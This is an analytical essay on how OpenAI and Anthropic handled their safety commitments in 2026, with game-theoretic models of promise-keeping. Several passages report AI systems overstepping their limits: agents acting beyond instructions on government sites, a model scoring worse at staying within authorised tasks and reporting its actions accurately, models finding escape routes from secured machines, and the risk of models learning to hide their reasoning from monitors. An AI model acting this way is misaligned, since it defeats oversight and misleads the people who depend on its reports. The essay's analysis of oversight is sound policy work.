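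OpenAI could reasonably weigh all this and decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, but another evaluator could have asked for more time. The framework doesn't set a level of refusal or monitoring at which the risk counts as "sufficiently" reduced. The threshold determined when OpenAI had to stop and consider the risk, but OpenAI itself decided how much risk reduction was enough, during the same weeks when it wanted to release the model.

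Outsiders also cannot tell how long the threshold delayed Astra's release without knowing when OpenAI had planned to launch it. The model came out four weeks after the first warning, but some of the testing would have taken place anyway.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer some of its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. These conditions left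 it entirely to OpenAI to decide when to resume and when to pause again.

Three days later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, pointed to two tests on which it did worse than its predecessor, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

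These reasons suggest that judgment, rather than a published rule, drove the decision. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. The framework contains no pass mark for either test, and OpenAI promises only to decide, when it plans a release, how to measure each safeguard and what level the safeguard must reach. OpenAI could therefore have lowered the standard that the model failed to meet without amending any document.

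A published rule may still have supported the same decision. A Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI lists good behaviour by the model among the possible safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably as good at cyberattacks as the version already on sale. If so, a decline in its behaviour would have made that requirement harder to meet. But the framework would have allowed OpenAI to compensate with stronger monitoring and release the model anyway.

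OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is hard to classify as keeping, escaping, revising or breaching a promise, because the company had not clearly promised anything about such a case. It is the clearest example so far of a developer using its discretion to be stricter than its written rule. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

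It also happened just after OpenAI had disclosed the incidents on government websites, when lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down and a badly behaved new model could have seriously damaged the company. In terms of the model described earlier, its bias towards too few safeguards was probably much smaller than usual that week. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same choice in a quiet month with a competitor about to launch, which is mainly when a promise is useful.

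### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

On 18 August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that was meant to cover training as well as release, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 28 September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use.

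Since then OpenAI has described its methods without replacing the framework. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how OpenAI had moved training and testing into an environment without internet access and used its own strongest models to look for ways out. The models found several, including routes out of secured virtual machines. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to release.

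OpenAI has good reasons to wait before rewriting its framework. It has learned a lot since August about which controls work, and a version written that month would probably already need changing. But the controls it adopted for Astra are now scattered across blog posts and a report on one model, and it isn't clear which of them are promises. OpenAI could stop requiring staff to pause unexplained activity after 30 minutes, or cut its monitoring to save computing power, without amending the framework or breaking a formal promise, because the framework includes neither practice.

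## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and was the old rule doing harm?

When Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI had a written promise to halt, but Anthropic had deleted its own less than six months earlier, on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the promise had been distorting Anthropic's safety work, and much of the case for the change depends on his account.

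### What version 3.0 changed

Until February, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The wording last appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and is not in Version 3.0. Williams and Freund point out that it is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the more modest promises that remain.

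Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises both lists from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, and would protect a model's weights from theft by states.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's promise for itself | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
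|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
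| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports | Argue convincingly that models won't do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete a list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and publish reports with outside review | Argue convincingly that state-backed users, malicious staff and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe, probably with security near SL4 |

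Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage, though it won't guarantee it. The main gap is in the other two rows, where the company recommends security against states but promises less for itself.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it didn't lower any protection already in place, but it did remove an obligation that was about to matter. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, arguing that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below this threshold. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The rewrite then dropped the threshold.

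Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, along with references to cyberattacks, which the old policy had kept under assessment. Williams and Freund guess that the company had come to see these threats as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By the summer, cyber incidents had led to the hardest decisions at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In exchange, Anthropic added the Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The reports also cover models that the company uses only internally, if those models pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

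Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because a careful developer that paused alone would let "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before having to do anything to keep it.

### Four amendments by July

Anthropic has amended the new policy four times, and none of the amendments restored the promise to stop.

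- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified that the threshold for automated AI research refers to the rate of progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and changed the rules for updates between Risk Reports.
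- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** reworded the AI research threshold again.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz worries that the new weapons threshold covers only one route to disaster, in which a model replaces scarce human experts. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect the company to reword a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that looked harmless, and to act anyway if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below it.

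Anthropic is still adding to its plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October Roadmap includes a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

### Karnofsky's case against the old rule

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of the policies, although Hubinger had publicly presented them as a better kind of pause.

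Karnofsky thinks a public promise helps when its target is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth the effort. The work on jailbreaks came close to meeting these conditions. Writing a public report on those defences has also been useful because, when someone at Anthropic proposes weakening a filter, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

The promise on security worked less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such people. He believes Anthropic would probably have met that easier version even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If he is right, Anthropic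 could not have met the stricter version in time, so the change it made to a footnote eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 was more than a minor edit. He also worries that the focus on stolen weights took effort away from ordinary security.

The next tier, ASL-4, was the main problem. The old policy mostly left it undefined, but people understood it to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic would have needed that protection once its models could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of that within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Teams could either try long shots that would probably waste their time or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't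 arrive soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal record produces a faster time than aiming for the world record.

The published evidence for this step is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite a RAND finding that security at SL5, the highest level, is "currently not possible", but according to Williams and Freund, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4. For SL4, readers have only Karnofsky's judgment that Anthropic could not reach it in two years without slowing down. He may well be right, since he knows the company's security better than outsiders do.

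Karnofsky's most serious charge is that the rule put an "enormous amount of pressure" on the people who judged whether models had crossed a threshold. They knew that an unfavourable finding could badly damage the company, which pushed them to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would cost a company 100, and that declaring the model over the threshold avoids that loss. If the declaration requires safeguards that cost 20, it is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 20%. If it requires a pause that costs 80, the chance must be above 80%. Staff who put the chance at 50% would therefore declare the model over the threshold if the rule required safeguards, but clear it on the same evidence if the rule required a pause.

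Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its ASL-3 safeguards without proof of danger fits this pattern, because the safeguards were ready and affordable. There is no public example of Anthropic avoiding a pause by clearing a model it should not have cleared. Karnofsky doesn't think the company has made unreasonable calls.

### The grey zone

The original plan assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when AI had become dangerous, and that this evidence would help persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. His example is biological weapons, where Anthropic was still in this zone more than nine months after it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

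The old policy required Anthropic to act at the start of the grey zone, when it could no longer rule out danger. A pause then would have been very expensive, and Anthropic would have had little evidence to show a sceptical legislator. Karnofsky thinks people would have seen it as crying wolf.

Karnofsky's argument counts against pausing as a way to get others to act. But a pause can also reduce the danger from the developer's own models, even if it convinces no one. For accidents inside the company, this benefit doesn't depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky gives it less attention, probably because he thinks the risk from Anthropic's existing models is not high and because he cares about what happens across the industry.

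### Why not wait for the escape clause?

Anthropic could have kept the policy until a model required a pause, then used the exception that applied if rivals were careless. Karnofsky doesn't think this would have been obviously wrong, but he gives several reasons against it.

One reason he gave was that the old rule was already distorting daily work. Another was that Anthropic would have had two incompatible plans, an achievable one in the Roadmap and an unachievable one in the policy. To avoid confusion, leaders would have had to tell staff, clearly and often, to follow the Roadmap. He also expected that using the clause would cause no useful public alarm, and that other developers would see that a company could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient without anyone minding. He thought a reasoned change made in advance would set a better example, and that the last possible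 moment might come soon.

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had.

- It could keep the promise and pause when necessary. It would fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause. It would then have a motive to play down the risk its models added.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

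They prefer dropping the commitment and explaining why, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises.

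The comparison leaves out intermediate options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a set capability level. It could also have kept a shorter pause. In the example above, a pause limited to a few weeks might cost 20 instead of 80, and staff would have no more reason to clear a doubtful model than they had with affordable safeguards. OpenAI later held back its largest training run for a matter of weeks and then restarted it, so a limited pause is at least feasible.

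### Could outsiders have judged the thresholds?

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and had wanted the change for a year, but his report of pressure is still believable because it reflects badly on the company. That pressure is as much a reason to change who decides as to drop the commitment to pause. In the example, an outside judge who wouldn't bear the losses from a pause would have no reason to wait until the chance of danger reached 80%.

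He has two kinds of reply. The practical one is that outside review was too new to depend on. An outsider would see highly sensitive information and could publish an unreasonable verdict that Anthropic could not rebut without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers were also hard to find, because many of Anthropic's staff have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them, and government agencies were unlikely to comment publicly on one company. The February policy therefore required outside review only for extremely capable models, though the company planned to start sooner.

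He also replies that outside judgment would remove the bias from the finding but would not make the promised pause a good idea. In the example, the company would still lose 80, and if rivals carried on, the public might gain very little.

Events have weakened the practical reply. By November 2026, METR had completed the kind of review that Karnofsky had considered so difficult. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had judged that they had not.

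The old policy used much the same test, a doubling of the normal rate of progress, for its highest AI research threshold. At that threshold it required security against state-backed thieves, and a developer that could not rule out having crossed a threshold had to act as if it had. In August Anthropic's security for model weights was still at ASL-3. Had the old policy remained in force and the company accepted METR's view, it would probably have had to pause within five months of the rewrite. Karnofsky was right that the last possible moment might be near. This also gives critics reason to suspect that the company removed the promise because it was about to apply.

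METR's review doesn't prove that outside judgment would have worked under the old rule. The verdict came almost four months after the date it concerned, a long time to wait when deciding whether to stop. Anthropic also gave METR access when an unfavourable finding would not force a pause. A company that risked a pause might have refused access or chosen a friendlier reviewer. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it didn't use that right.

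### Would a pause have raised the alarm?

A pause is a more convincing warning than a document because it is expensive, and a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be unlikely to carry one out. Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted action on the wider problem, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction.

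Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them. But in the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down. Committing to a pause in advance would require defining the right circumstances, and he has very little confidence that he could do so.

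The reaction to OpenAI's slowdown in August partly tests Karnofsky's prediction, and it was better than he expected. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Karnofsky had also written that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. OpenAI did slow part of its work for weeks, citing its framework, although the Hugging Face breach probably caused more of the delay.

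That breach also limits how far the two cases can be compared. OpenAI could point to a real attack by its own agents, so the public didn't have to take the danger on trust. Anthropic would have had no such event to point to in February, and the pause Karnofsky feared might have lasted years. The August episode suggests that a short pause after a visible failure can be credible, so his argument about the grey zone mostly still holds.

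### The first hard decisions under the new policy

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's safety report. The company put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. Cybersecurity was the main worry, so Anthropic offered the model to selected partners first and delayed a wider release. The policy no longer covered cyberattacks, so this caution was discretionary.

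Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long, was a larger test. It covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which the company intended only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged Model 2 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Model 2 solved 62.8% of a set of problems drawn from the company's own past research, and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would solve about 85%.

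Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium". He notes that the ratings don't seem to have strict definitions, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would move a model from one to the next. Under the old policy, even a disputed threshold had a stated consequence, but no rating in the new system obliges Anthropic to stop.

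Anthropic also reported that it had failed to maintain some of the minimum safeguards it had promised. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lapse, which lasted eleven months. The chats came from roughly 50,000 people whom outside firms had engaged to give feedback on the models, and the filters were off because the traffic was labeled as internal use. A lapse that long must have begun before February, so neither the old promise nor the new one had prevented it.

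In another disclosure, Anthropic estimated that its grading system accidentally had access to the model's private reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which Anthropic relies on heavily to monitor its models.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered so much embarrassing information. This supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would be more honest once an unfavourable finding no longer had dire consequences. The support is only modest, since Anthropic also published its own lapses in 2024, when the old promise was in force.

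Anthropic concluded in the report that the benefits of continuing to develop its models outweighed the risks. According to Axios, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause, which made Anthropic look like the less cautious of the two.

Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that Anthropic had also stopped some work. It had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models after three incidents disclosed in July, and had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

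These pauses don't strictly contradict the August statement. Anthropic had argued that growing abilities alone didn't require a pause as long as its safeguards worked, and it stopped work because some safeguards had failed. But the statement depended mainly on the condition "if we follow our safeguards", and Anthropic already knew of the three incidents when it published the statement. A reader in mid-August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic saw no need to pause anything.

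Anthropic finished its in-house method for finding jailbreaks early, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's hope that the Roadmap would push staff as the old requirements had. However, the goal was to match the outsiders in its reward scheme for finding jailbreaks. Mowshowitz read the August report as showing that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so the company could meet its goal and still be behind the best testers.

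In mid-November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Whichever part it was, the policy contained no promise to stop. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported a pause on general releases, which was meant to let safety and security keep up with development.

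That is close to the condition in the promise Anthropic had deleted, but the pause covers less. The old wording applied to training as well as release, and a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He didn't specify what evidence would convince Anthropic of that.

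## What does it cost to revise a public promise?

Anthropic deleted its pause commitment in February 2026 and kept the freedom to decide when to pause. Whether other developers will make such promises, and whether anyone will believe them, depends partly on how much Anthropic lost by deleting its own, because a promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can drop it and lose little.

### Reputation as a penalty

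In *Rules versus Discretion*, Barro (1984) gives the example of governments that borrow abroad without collateral. He thinks they repay mainly because lenders would expect a government that defaulted once to default again.

The same fear could keep the developer in the earlier example to its promise. Once others had trusted it, skipping a promised safeguard raised its payoff from 4 to 8. But if it will reach a long series of thresholds, and nobody will trust it again after one broken promise, it gets −2 instead of 4 at every later threshold, a loss of 6 each time.

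How much this matters depends on δ, the weight the developer gives to the next threshold compared with the present one. The first future loss counts as 6δ, the one after it as 6δ², and so on. The whole series adds up to 6δ/(1 − δ), so keeping the promise pays if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4

So δ must be at least 0.4. More generally, if breaking a promise gains G now and loses L at each later threshold, δ must be at least G/(G + L).

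A developer's δ can be low because it is impatient or because it doubts that trust will matter later. For example, it might care 90% as much about the next threshold as about this one, but see only a 40% chance that anyone's trust will matter by then. Its δ would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it would break the promise.

The penalty is also weaker if the public forgives quickly. If people distrust the developer for only one round, it compares a gain of 4 with a loss of 6δ, so it keeps its promise only if δ is at least 0.67. Barro and Gordon also assume that distrust lasts one period. In their model, the central bank gains as much from cheating today as it loses in the next period, so a bank that gives the future any less weight than the present will cheat. Reputation alone therefore can't support a promise of zero inflation.

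A bank with δ = 0.5 can still credibly make a weaker promise of about 0.67% inflation, compared with the 2% that a bank without a rule delivers in the earlier example. This promise is easier to keep because the bank gains less by breaking it. A developer with a modest reputation may likewise do better with a modest promise that people believe than with a strict one they don't believe, which supports Karnofsky's preference for ambitious but achievable goals.

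### What happens when few rounds remain?

Suppose everyone knows that only three thresholds remain. At the third, the developer has no future trust to lose, so it will break its promise. Others can foresee this and won't trust it, so the developer has no later trust to protect at the second threshold and will break that promise too. The same reasoning applies to the first, so reputation doesn't protect any of the three promises.

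The reasoning depends on people knowing which round is the last. If another round is always likely enough, reputation can still work. But Barro and Gordon expect a government to give the future less weight in wartime, and a developer close to a decisive advance may be in a similar position. It may believe its next model will put it permanently ahead, or change the world so much that its old reputation won't matter.

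The gain from skipping a safeguard probably also grows as the stakes rise. If it goes from 4 to 24 while the loss at each later threshold stays at 6, δ has to be at least 24/30, or 0.8. The developer therefore needs to care more about the future just when it probably expects to need other people's trust least. Outsiders can't observe δ, but they have a reason to discount a company's promises if it predicts such an advance within a few years.

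An immediate penalty would avoid this problem. Employees can resign the day a company breaks its promise, and newspapers can report the breach the next morning.

### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Political scientists call this kind of penalty an audience cost. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers a penalty that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Because bluffing risks this penalty, a leader who keeps escalating reveals something about how willing the country is to fight.

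These costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders avoid threats they expect to abandon. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz used a survey experiment instead. He told American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to use force against the invader but had not followed through. The United States did not fight in either version, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

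Leaders may not be able to choose the size of this penalty. According to Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Tomz found that the penalty for backing down was larger once fighting had begun, but found no evidence that a show of force beforehand increased it. If the same is true of companies, wording a promise more strongly may do little to increase the penalty for breaking it.

Later experiments by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the public's disapproval of a leader's inconsistency from its disapproval of the leader's making a threat at all. Criticism of Anthropic can be divided in the same way. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Oliver Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and wrote that Anthropic should never have published it. He thought the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise.

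The leader's explanation matters too. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that a president who justified backing down with new information suffered a smaller penalty. This helps a developer that has really learned something, but one that is merely tempted to break its promise can give the same explanation, and outsiders often can't check it. Anthropic's case was mixed, since only some of its reasons were new.

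These experiments measure what people say about an imaginary president, and a company's position differs in at least two ways. Customers can't vote a chief executive out, and much of the audience may prefer the new policy. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, for instance, wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024 but that racing was the right move by 2026. Someone who holds that view has little reason to punish Anthropic for being inconsistent. Studies of actual crises also suggest that audience costs are fairly rare, partly because people care more about the policy than about whether the leader followed through on a threat.

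### Why do sensible changes cause resentment?

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks version 3.0 substantially improves on the company's earlier policies. He also reported feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first one.

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore offered an explanation for this kind of reaction. They argued that an agreement shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that someone who gets less feels cheated and retaliates by doing only what the contract strictly requires.

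Suppose a contract allows any price between 10 and 20. The buyer feels entitled to 10 and the seller to 20. If they settle on 16, the buyer feels cheated out of 6 and the seller out of 4. Their grievances would total 10 at any price in the range. If each side then withholds effort, costing the other an amount equal to 30% of the withholding side's grievance, they lose 3 in total. A contract that fixed the price at 15 would cause no resentment, but the seller would refuse to deliver if its costs rose to 17. So a flexible contract helps the parties adapt but gives them more to resent.

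Anthropic's policy contained both a commitment to pause and a right to revise the document, and Thomas concedes that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant. Readers who relied on the commitment felt entitled to a pause, while the company felt entitled to revise the policy. A good reason for the revision doesn't remove the grievance, because people compare what they got with what they thought they had agreed to.

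People who feel let down by a revised promise can withhold goodwill, much as an aggrieved party to a contract withholds effort in Hart and Moore's theory. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post no longer took anything Anthropic publishes at face value. Staff might stop volunteering for extra work, and outside researchers might assume the worst when a report is ambiguous. But the theory concerns two parties to a contract, and most of those who felt let down by Anthropic had signed nothing and owed it no effort.

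### What happened to companies that missed their climate targets?

Corporate climate targets allow a test on a much larger scale, because many companies have set them voluntarily and some have now come due. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American firms in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

A company can miss a target without admitting it. Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a climate target for 2020, but its financial statements did not mention that target when the year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

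Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020, which together produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data, and counted a target as "disappeared" if a company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results.

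| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Some companies dropped an emissions target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. But of the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from company emissions, 63% would have failed. Only 15% disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

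Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties by comparing companies that had missed their targets with companies that had met them. They found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental shareholder proposals, except that the ratings firm MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. With only 88 failures, they could have overlooked a small penalty, but a large one would probably have shown up.

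Announcing a target, by contrast, improved a company's media sentiment and its environmental ratings. In the earlier example's terms, these companies received the 10 for being trusted when they made the promise and lost almost nothing when they broke it. If the developer loses 6 at each later threshold only when the press notices its broken promise, and the press notices 3 times in 88, the expected loss falls to about 0.2 per threshold. The developer would then keep its word only if δ were at least 0.95.

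The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz did about 4% and 6% worse than expected in the days around the articles, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases don't prove much, and other news may have moved the shares. But the press seems to have relied on companies to report their own failures, so any penalty fell on those that did.

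AI developers are easier to watch than a thousand manufacturers, because there are only a few of them and groups such as the Midas Project compare each new document with the last. Attention seems to help. Companies with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped fewer of them, although those companies may also differ in other ways.

### How did people react to Anthropic's change?

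When Anthropic announced its rewrite, almost all the mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, according to Mowshowitz. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments, and *Time* reported that the company was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he didn't think the change was a U-turn.

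People who had followed the policy closely were more specific about what they had lost. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and now that had gone too. The repeated model describes the same loss of reputation, except that Anthropic still had some trust to lose after the first disappointment.

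Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Anthropic he thought it had benefited from the old promise. In his view, the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. He also thought it plausible, though he couldn't confirm it, that the promise had helped attract investors who cared about safety.

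Thomas's answer is valuable because he works for Anthropic. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He expected that staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics, and he declined to comment on fundraising. He also wrote that Anthropic and its employees, himself included, had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound so ironclad. His answer supports the earlier example's assumption that a developer benefits when people believe its promise.

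The reactions are much weaker evidence of what the company lost. They come from people who care enough about AI safety to argue about it online, and they don't show how many employees left, how many applicants stayed away or whether any customer changed supplier. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public eight months after the rewrite, so the change did not cripple it. But no otherwise identical company kept its promise, so we can't make the kind of comparison that Jiang and colleagues made between companies that met their targets and companies that missed them.

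The clearest loss so far is in what Anthropic can say without objection. After it rewrote its policy, Mowshowitz objected whenever its staff said they were "committed" to something, and thought they should say "intending" instead. Habryka argued that nobody could now accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment, because it had gone to such lengths to explain that its policy wasn't one. If many people agree, Anthropic would find it harder to make a believable promise in a future negotiation, when it might badly need to.

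Anthropic's candour may also have made the reaction harsher. The commenter who had stopped taking Anthropic at face value was also distressed that people punished it more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for, in the commenter's view, never taking safety seriously. The response was much smaller when OpenAI quietly dropped its tests of fine-tuned models in 2025. The size of the promises explains part of the difference, but companies with climate targets show a similar pattern, in which those that owned up received the bad press.

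### Who pays when a developer loosens its promise?

The 6 in the example covers only the developer's own loss. Other people also lose when the promise is revised, and the developer has no reason to count their losses when it decides whether to revise.

Rival developers lose out if their own promises become less believable. In the earlier example, a binding promise was worth making only if the trust it earned was worth more than 4. Suppose one company's retreat makes people so sceptical that the value of the trust a rival can earn falls from 10 to 3. The rival would then have been better off without its promise, and the next company would have no reason to make one. Mowshowitz fears something like this, since many people had regarded Anthropic as the developer most likely to keep its word. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

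In a possible parallel, Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set climate targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. One possible explanation is that the later companies had noticed that missing a target carried no penalty. Another is that the greenest companies signed up first.

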